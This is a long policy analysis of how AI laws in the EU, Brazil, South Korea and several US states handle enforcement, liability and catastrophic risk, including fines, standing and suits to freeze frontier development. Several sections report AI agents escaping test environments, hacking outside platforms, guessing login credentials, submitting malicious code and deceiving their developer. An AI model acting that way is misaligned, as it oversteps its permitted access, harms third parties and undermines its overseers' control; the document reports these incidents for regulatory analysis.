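The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three reporting channels opened by the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The public can report developers of AI systems that the office supervises. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can report the model's developer, and people who work with developers can report violations as whistleblowers. Only whistleblowers can stay anonymous, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes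 covering Google and Meta systems*. Everyone else must identify themselves so the office can check whether they are entitled to complain.

These complaint channels are not well suited to a company that suffers a cyberattack planned with a chatbot. The company can complain about the chatbot as a system, but the duty to assess whether a model helps attackers falls on the model's developer, and the channel for complaints about model developers is meant for their business customers. The company can still write to the office, which may investigate on its own initiative, but it can't force the office to investigate.

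South Korea's science ministry decides whether to pursue a breach of the AI Basic Act. In California, New York and Colorado, only the attorney general can seek penalties under the new AI laws, though California also lets whistleblowers bring claims.

### What an injured person must prove

Someone who sues normally has to prove that the company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. This is difficult when the evidence is inside a model they cannot examine. Under Article 37 of Brazil's bill, the judge must reverse the burden of proof if the victim is the weaker party or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. The company would then have to disprove the conditions for liability. Existing law would still set those conditions, mainly the civil code and the consumer code, which often makes suppliers liable without fault.

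In 2022 the European Commission proposed a similar law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on the national laws of the 27 member states.

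The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from companies for damage caused by defective products, including software and AI. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the person shows that the defect or link is likely.

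Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the attacked company cannot recover its own losses this way. They can claim only for death, physical or psychological injury, damage to property not used purely for work, and loss of private data. A rejected applicant has usually suffered none of these harms. Anna Keller, the dentist whom a chatbot falsely accused of fraud, would have a claim only if the accusation made her ill.

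The patient who follows a chatbot's wrong medical answer has a better case, but the directive's recitals state that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice applied that idea in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes and a reader was injured. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot's developer could argue that its answers are also information, and the patient could reply that the defect is in the software that produced them. The patient's reply seems stronger because the newspaper printed the same text for everybody, while the chatbot generated advice from the patient's own symptoms. Courts have yet to decide the point under the new directive.

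Job applicants in the EU have to rely on anti-discrimination law. If an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the law already requires the employer to prove that there was none. But those facts are hard to find. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that a rejected software developer, Galina Meister, had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although if the employer refused to give any information, a court could count that against it. The AI Act's right to an explanation could supply some of these facts once it has practical effect.

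### What officials must show and can order

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to use three powers over model developers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as steps of increasing severity:

1. **Request information.** The office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and other compliance documents.
2. **Evaluate the model.** If the documents are insufficient, or its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including source code.
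3. **Require measures.** If the developer has broken its duties or the model poses a serious systemic risk, the office can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The developer can avoid the third step by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, but it does not have to show that anyone was harmed.

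Under Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, model developers that refuse information or access face the same maximum fine as for their other breaches, 3% of turnover or €15 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum for these refusals, 1% or €7.5 million, but the 1% figure appears in a different article, on giving authorities and testing bodies misleading information. Under the lower maximum, a developer with a dangerous model might find it cheaper to refuse an inspection than to fail one.

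The 2026 Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. According to Orrick, the office can inspect companies remotely or on site and recover its costs if it finds a breach. The AI Office therefore supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, while a national authority normally supervises a recruitment tool that another company builds on OpenAI's model. If the tool discriminates because of a fault in the model, both regulators may have to work on the problem.

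Under Brazil's bill, sectoral authorities would supervise AI in their own fields, and the data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate them and cover activities that have no regulator. A general-purpose chatbot would probably fall to the ANPD. Authorities could suspend a system's development, supply or operation, temporarily or permanently, and ban the use of particular databases. They could also act before finishing a case if they had a well-founded fear of irreparable damage. Their power to suspend development would be limited, because the bill largely excludes work done before release.

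South Korea's ministry can fine a company directly for failing to tell users about the AI or to appoint a required local representative. Shin & Kim list a corrective order as the sanction for a missing label or a breach of the high-impact duties. The act allows a fine if the company disobeys the order. A company that neglects its human oversight can therefore avoid a fine by correcting the problem after the ministry notices.

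In California, the attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty under SB 53. The case can be fairly simple, because it requires proof only that a large developer failed to publish a required document, made a false statement about catastrophic risk, failed to report an incident or departed from its own safety framework, not that the model is dangerous. But SB 53 gives no one the power to order a dangerous model off the market. Its penalties also apply only to large developers, so a start-up with a very capable model and little revenue must report incidents but faces no penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't.

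### The first enforcement actions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties.

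Two incidents that summer gave the office its first specific cases. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the office's scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel* page).

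In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

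Constantin's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act does not cover a model that escapes from a test, because it exempts research and testing. The exemption concerns work done before a model goes on the market, so it is a better defence for an unreleased model than for one the company was already selling. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the Commission could be unable to impose a fine for an escape even after establishing all the facts.

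Regulators do not seem to have announced any formal case or penalty under South Korea's AI Basic Act or California's SB 53. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the Korean ministry had rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. However, companies run almost no risk of a fine during the first-year grace period. The Brazilian bill, Colorado's replacement law and New York's enforcement powers are not yet in force.

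### What one developer could pay

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including 2 billion reais in Brazil. The table gives the maximum fine for a single breach and how long the company takes to bring in that much revenue. The conversions use assumed rates of 6 reais, 1,700 won and 1.15 dollars to the euro.

| Law | Ceiling | Maximum for this developer | Equivalent turnover |
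|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | €1.4 billion | 26 days |
| GDPR, most serious breaches | 4% or €20 million, whichever is higher | €800 million | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, model duties | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | €600 million | 11 days |
| Brazil, Bill 2338 (pending) | 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais | 40 million reais | 3 hours |
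| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | $1 million or $3 million | 23 or 69 minutes |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | 23 minutes |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30 million won | 30 million won | 28 seconds |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | $20,000 | $20,000 | 27 seconds |

The EU's maximum fine for model breaches is about 90 times Brazil's, mainly because the EU bases fines on worldwide turnover and sets no fixed monetary cap. If the developer's Brazilian revenue grew to 5 billion reais, 2% would be 100 million, but Brazil's cap would limit the fine to 50 million. Canada's lapsed AIDA would have set fines closer to the EU's, at up to 5% of worldwide revenue for the most serious offences.

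Colorado's penalty for a single violation is small, but its consumer law counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction. An employer that failed to send 1,000 rejected applicants the required description of the decision could in theory owe $20 million. The state would find it harder to multiply violations this way against a model developer, which has few duties to individual applicants.

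The maximum fine is also a poor guide to how serious a breach is. Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL, notes that the 3% ceiling applies to breaches of transparency duties as well as model duties. A company that fails to tell users they are talking to a chatbot faces the same maximum fine as one that never tests whether its model can help with a biological weapon. The Commission or national authority can impose less than the maximum, and must consider how serious the breach was.

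Orders to withdraw or suspend a model can cost a developer more than fines. If a fifth of the developer's turnover came from the EU and depended on one model, withdrawing that model for three months would cost €1 billion in sales, compared with a maximum fine of €600 million. In Brazil, a one-month suspension could cost about 167 million reais, four times the maximum fine. Regulators may therefore hesitate to issue such orders, especially when hospitals and businesses depend on the model. South Korea could gain the most from these orders, because no large developer will change its plans to avoid a fine of 30 million won.

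### Private claims and public regulators

Injured people can sue even if a regulator decides not to act. Colorado's attorney general declined to enforce the state's first AI act, and the legislature funded less than half of one staff position to enforce its replacement. Under a law like Brazil's, a rejected applicant could have gone to court anyway. A successful claimant can also receive compensation, while fines go to the state.

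People can sue only if they know something happened to them. An applicant may never learn that a tool ranked them, and a company may never learn that its attacker used a chatbot, since the conversation is on the developer's servers. Reversing the burden of proof does not help someone who doesn't know they have a reason to sue. A collective suit can help if an association finds a pattern across many applicants, but the association needs data to find one. If a model has a hidden ability to help attackers, there may be no evidence of it outside the developer until an attack succeeds.

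Regulators can ask for that evidence in advance, provided they have enough staff to understand the answers. Before the AI Office's powers took effect, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to figures from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not cover the same work, but the gap is large. The scientific panel's 60 independent experts can help, but they cannot replace permanent staff who follow each developer from one model to the next.

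In November, three organisations, including Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. They also asked the Commission to go beyond information requests, if necessary by imposing fines and removing models from the market. The capacity to check claims matters more for now, because an official who cannot check a developer's test results has little basis for ordering a model off the market.

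Public enforcement of data protection law can be slow. Christoph attributes delays under the GDPR to fragmentation among national authorities, some of them short of resources. Italy fined OpenAI nineteen months after imposing an emergency ban, and a court later annulled the fine. EU legislators tried to address the delays in 2025 with a regulation that normally gives authorities 15 months for a cross-border investigation, but it applies only from April 2027. The AI Act avoids disputes over which country is in charge by having one office enforce its rules for models.

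The Commission's draft rules would also give it five years to impose a fine, and six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This would stop a company from escaping a fine by dragging out the case. It would not protect people exposed to a dangerous model in the meantime, and the developer may have replaced that model several times before the Commission reaches a decision.

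Several of these systems rely on enforcers with limited independence. South Korea's science ministry enforces a law that is mostly about promoting the AI industry. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also wants European companies to adopt AI and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the developers are based. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that a Commission official promised "constructive dialogue" with developers before the first requests went out. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had stayed silent after the first autonomous intrusion. The requests that followed partly address that complaint, but dialogue is useful only if developers believe that the office will eventually impose a penalty.

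Public enforcement can also make private claims easier. If the Commission published a finding that a developer had ignored a mandatory safety duty, a patient injured by that developer's chatbot could cite the finding in a claim under the Product Liability Directive. If the duty was meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court would have to presume a defect, and the patient would not have to examine the model.

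## How each design handles catastrophic harm

An official who wants a dangerous model off the market has to show that the law covers the danger. The laws describe harm very differently, and the scale of a disaster does not always matter legally.

| Law | Harm it names | Does scale matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Risks to people's "rights and freedoms" from the use of personal data | Yes, when an authority sets a fine |
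| Council of Europe convention | Interference with "human rights, democracy and the rule of law" | Yes, precautions should reflect severity and probability |
| EU AI Act, model rules | Harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole" | Yes, the risk must be able to spread "at scale" |
| Brazil, Bill 2338 (pending) | Harm to "individual and social fundamental rights" | Only in that the impact must be "significant" |
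| Canada, AIDA (lapsed) | Physical, psychological or economic harm "to an individual", damage to their property, biased output | No |
| South Korea, safety track | Effects on fundamental rights | Yes, the effects must be widespread |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | An adverse "consequential decision" about a person | No |
| California and New York | Death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes, there is a fixed minimum |

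Only California and New York set a numerical threshold for catastrophic harm. Elsewhere, a lawyer has to argue that a blackout or an epidemic would violate rights or endanger public security, which is harder to do when the event is only forecast than after it has happened.

### Why individual claims fit catastrophes badly

Suppose a chatbot could help someone with modest training produce a dangerous virus, but nobody has tried yet. Courts usually require people who sue to show that a danger affects them more than others, and no one can show that here because everyone shares the danger. They also can't point to something that has already happened to them, as a rejected job applicant can point to a decision.

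If somebody releases the virus, the victims will be known, but they will have to trace their illness to the chatbot. A criminal will have made the decision, other companies will have sold the equipment, and most of the knowledge may have come from textbooks. A court could treat the criminal's choice as the sole cause. This obstacle is smaller when an AI agent acts by itself. When an OpenAI agent broke into the platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, there was no outside criminal whose choice a court could treat as the cause.

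The damage may also exceed what the developer could pay. If the virus killed ten million people and courts awarded $1 million for each death, the total would be $10 trillion. A developer worth $2 trillion could pay at most a fifth of that, and less once its value fell. Insurance may not cover the rest. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against five AI developers, cites a stock market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

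Money cannot undo such a harm either, since it can replace a lost salary but not a dead family. A developer that lost control of an AI system might be unable to regain control even under a court order. Limited assets and irreversible harm make compensation nearly useless, but they are also good reasons for a right to demand precautions beforehand. Courts have considered that kind of right in cases about industrial disasters and climate change.

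### What disaster and climate cases offer

In April 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum beside it. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. Maşallah Öneryıldız, who lost nine relatives, took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which held in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) that the state had violated the right to life because officials knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk and had not taken the necessary measures. The right to life therefore includes a duty to regulate dangerous activities in advance. But Öneryıldız brought his case after the explosion, when the victims were known.

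The Dutch Supreme Court's *Urgenda* judgment of December 2019 concerned harm that mostly lay in the future. The court ordered the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life. The claimant was a foundation, which Dutch law allows to sue on behalf of a large group. The government argued that Dutch emissions were a tiny part of the world's total, but the court held that each country must do its part. That reasoning could help a claimant answer a developer who argues that a competitor's model would have helped the attacker as much.

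In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights decided a complaint by four Swiss women and an association of older women, the KlimaSeniorinnen. The judgment, *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), sets separate tests for whether individuals and associations can bring a claim. The threshold for individuals is especially high, and none of the four women met it. The association had standing and won. According to the court's *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*, people have a right to effective state protection from the serious effects of climate change on their lives, health and quality of life. But the court still does not allow an *actio popularis*, a claim that anyone may bring in the public interest. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* welcomes the opening for associations but argues that the judgment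 effectively excludes individuals.

Nine months later, in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy*, the court instead accepted individual applicants and dismissed the associations' complaints, according to the environmental law group ClientEarth. The case concerned years of illegal waste dumping and burning in a part of Campania with about 2.9 million inhabitants. The successful applicants lived in the affected municipalities and did not have to prove that the waste had caused a particular illness.

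A claim by someone who fears an AI catastrophe could fail under both judgments. Nobody lives near a dangerous model as people in Campania lived near the waste, so an individual would struggle to show that they are more affected than the general public. An association would have to persuade the court to extend a rule it has so far limited to climate change.

Climate claimants also had better evidence. Scientists measure emissions, and governments had accepted reduction targets, so the Dutch judges could order a specific percentage. There is no agreed figure for how capable a model may safely become. A court might find it easier to order a procedure, such as independent testing before release, than to set a limit.

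### From states to companies

These human rights duties bind states. A claimant could argue that a European state violates the right to life if it knows that AI models may help with mass killing but does not require anyone to test them. If the claimant won, the state would have to regulate, but the judgment would not itself bind any developer. Most leading developers are also American, and the United States is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

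Courts have been more cautious when climate claimants have sued companies directly. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeal court cancelled the order in November 2024. It accepted that Shell has a duty of care to limit its emissions, but found insufficient scientific basis for setting a particular percentage for one company. A judge could similarly accept that an AI developer must take care but decline to say which model is too dangerous to build.

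A German case shows how probable a future harm may need to be for a claim to succeed. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the energy company RWE to make it help pay for protecting his home from a glacial lake. In May 2025 the appeal court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle owe such a payment, but it dismissed his claim because the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years was only about 1%. Someone suing over a future harm from AI would probably have no agreed estimate of its probability.

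Brazilian law removes the problem of standing and applies to companies as well as the state. Its 1990 consumer code recognises "diffuse" rights, which belong jointly to an indefinite number of people connected only by circumstance, such as everyone who breathes a city's air. "Collective" rights, by contrast, belong to a group with a legal relationship in common, such as a bank's customers. Protection from an AI-assisted epidemic looks like a diffuse right, so a public prosecutor could ask a court to order a developer to take precautions without identifying potential victims.

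Bill 2338 would make this easier by adding specific duties that a prosecutor could enforce. Its definition of systemic risk also refers to both social and individual rights. The prosecutor would still need evidence of what the model can do. Public officials can demand documents, but they may not know what to ask for unless the developer has run the right tests.

### Capability instead of purpose

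Use-based tiers fail for a different reason, which is that a system's stated purpose can leave out its dangerous uses. Finding a software flaw in order to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, but a developer selling a coding assistant mentions only repairs. Even the critical infrastructure entries in the EU and Brazilian lists cover AI that helps run a power grid, but not AI used to attack one. A model that escapes from a test may not have a commercial purpose yet, so there may be no use to classify.

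Defenders of risk tiers can reply that legislators can add a class defined by capability. The EU did this with its rules on systemic risk, and the Code of Practice lists four dangers that signatories must assess. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines the class as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones.

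If a law defines a class of models by comparison with the best ones, dangerous models can fall outside it as the best models improve. A new model in 2029 that is as good at designing viruses as the leading models of 2026 may be far behind the state of the art, but it would be just as dangerous unless defences had improved. Legislators could instead name a fixed ability, such as giving a novice working help with a weapon. A developer would then have to test for that ability to know whether the law applied.

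Legislators also have to decide how precise the duties should be. Specific rules, such as a required test for dangerous abilities, are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with broad principles and making the rules more specific over time. They reason that the risks are poorly understood and that developers know more than regulators about how to reduce them.

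They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they want regulators and third parties to watch closely how developers apply the principles. California and New York have followed the advice on flexibility but don't require audits. The EU comes closer to the recommended oversight because its AI Office can test models itself, provided it has the staff.

A tiered law can deal with catastrophic risk only if one of its classes applies regardless of a model's purpose. That class may still be of little use if its duties begin only when a developer puts a model on the market.

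### Harm before release

Several models broke into outside systems in 2026 while developers were testing them. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 31 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details. The UK AI Security Institute also reported that an Anthropic model it was testing submitted malicious code to a real software project. Models have caused similar problems during companies' internal use.

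The next table applies the laws to an unreleased model, treating those not yet in force as if they were.

| Law | The model stays inside the developer's network | The model breaks into another company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed | The Commission thinks the Act applies if the EU market is affected; some lawyers disagree |
| California, SB 53 | A large developer must assess catastrophic risks from internal use | A report is due only after death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk |
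| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same, with a shorter deadline |
| Council of Europe convention | Excluded | Covered if the test could interfere with human rights |
| Brazil, Bill 2338 | Excluded | Perhaps covered, because tests in real conditions must comply |
| South Korea | Probably no duty | Probably no duty |
| GDPR | Duties over any personal data used in training | Also duties over personal data that the model copies |

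California's law covers internal use more clearly than the others, but its reporting duty would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face incident if the agent had not deceived OpenAI, because no death or injury seems to have been reported. A regulator would want to know about a break-in like this before a worse one happens.

The EU dispute is over Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports the view of Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, that the Act "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing". A Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a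 laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for regulation but a less convincing reading of the Act. Article 2(8) keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent on the open internet has reached the real world, but an accident hardly fits that definition.

The Commission also made a broader argument to Soares's publication, Tech Policy Press, that developers' duties on a model's systemic risk run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, a developer could break the Act by assessing risks badly during development, even if nothing escaped. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who think the summer incidents could count as such a failure. Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the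 Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that hosts shared code. The Act would not have required that report if it wholly exempted testing.

In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) argues that once a company builds a model into a system for its own staff, it has put that system into service, and a recital then treats the model as being on the market. In a summary, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research interprets the testing exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. Companies often use models internally before selling them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release.

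Pistillo calls the question open. The same recital exempts some purely internal processes, and the Act also exempts models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research. A developer that uses a model to design its successor could rely on either exemption. Such work, known as recursive self-improvement, was also on the agenda for the October special meeting of the European Commission's scientific panel.

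Even if the Act applies, its strongest remedy, an order to withdraw a model from the market, does nothing about a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can also say it has shut the model down and moved to another. He suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. According to Constantin, the AI Office has started by asking developers whether they run models in environments that the models cannot escape.

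Older law has fewer gaps here because computer crime and negligence law can apply whether or not a product is on sale. According to Bot Mutiny, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls in Europe for AI liability rules, partly because it is unclear who is responsible for harm during testing. The new Product Liability Directive may not settle this. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels, told Soares that a manufacturer could argue that it lost control of the product against its will.

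### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their legal theory does not require an injured client, but they still face serious obstacles.

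The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, a claimant can use it to enforce other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful. Two are letting AI systems improve themselves and building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. The other three are deploying systems that could cause a catastrophe, break into other people's computers or escape the developer's control. The complaint also calls the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares.

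The claim about hacking looks strongest, because hacking is already illegal and the complaint can cite real incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. The companies can still reply that computer crime laws generally require somebody to act knowingly, and that nobody told the models to break in. The claims about self-improvement and superintelligence are weaker. California's legislature passed SB 53 to regulate the most capable models without banning their development, so a judge may decide that a ban is up to legislators.

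Standing is another obstacle. Since 2004, the Unfair Competition Law has required private claimants to have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it spent staff time countering the practice it complains about. The nonprofits may be able to show this, but the companies will probably argue that some of these groups would campaign against AI anyway.

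The complaint relies heavily on executives' own warnings. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 25% risk that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Such quotations make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But an estimate about AI as a whole does not show what any one company's next model would do, and an order against five companies would not stop their foreign competitors. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that some lawyers doubt the merits of suing before a disaster happens.

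According to Bot Mutiny, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and no ruling seems to have been reported since. A public official may have a better chance because a state does not have to show financial loss in the same way. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November.

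Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of breaking competition law by agreeing to slow down. A court order to stop would protect a company from that accusation better than a voluntary agreement.

### Present harms and future ones

Some critics fear that laws aimed at catastrophe distract from harms that already happen. In March 2023, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument against an open letter that called for a pause in AI training. They wanted regulators to address what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and taking people's data. These harms have known victims, so regulating them doesn't require estimating the probability of an event that has never occurred.

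The Code of Practice supports the critics better than the sequence of recent laws does. Its drafters took discrimination off the compulsory list but kept biological weapons and loss of control on it. The sequence of laws also seems to support the critics, since the EU postponed its duties for hiring tools but kept its duties for the largest models on schedule, and Colorado dropped its duty to prevent discrimination five months after New York's governor signed a law on catastrophic risk. But fear of catastrophe did not cause either retreat. The EU acted because its technical standards were late, and Colorado acted because its politicians worried about over-regulation.

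In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is useful evidence about voters, but weaker evidence about legislators and regulators, whose time and staff are limited.

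American officials still pursue present harms under older laws. Eight state attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of the claims resemble those that Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media. Such suits can punish a company and change its products, but they usually come after people have been hurt.

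The case for giving catastrophe priority rests on scale and irreversibility. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of ten million deaths averages 10,000 deaths a year, and a society that does not survive a mistake cannot learn from it. But nobody knows how to estimate that probability, and if it is really one in a million, the average falls to ten. People who distrust such estimates can still accept cheap precautions, such as testing models and reporting any that escape human control, without agreeing that catastrophe should take priority over everything else.

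Legislators can address both kinds of harm, while a regulator with a small staff has to choose between them. Access to a model, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents can help against both bias and loss of control. The tests have to differ, because showing that a model cannot help with a biological weapon does not show whether it marks down older applicants.
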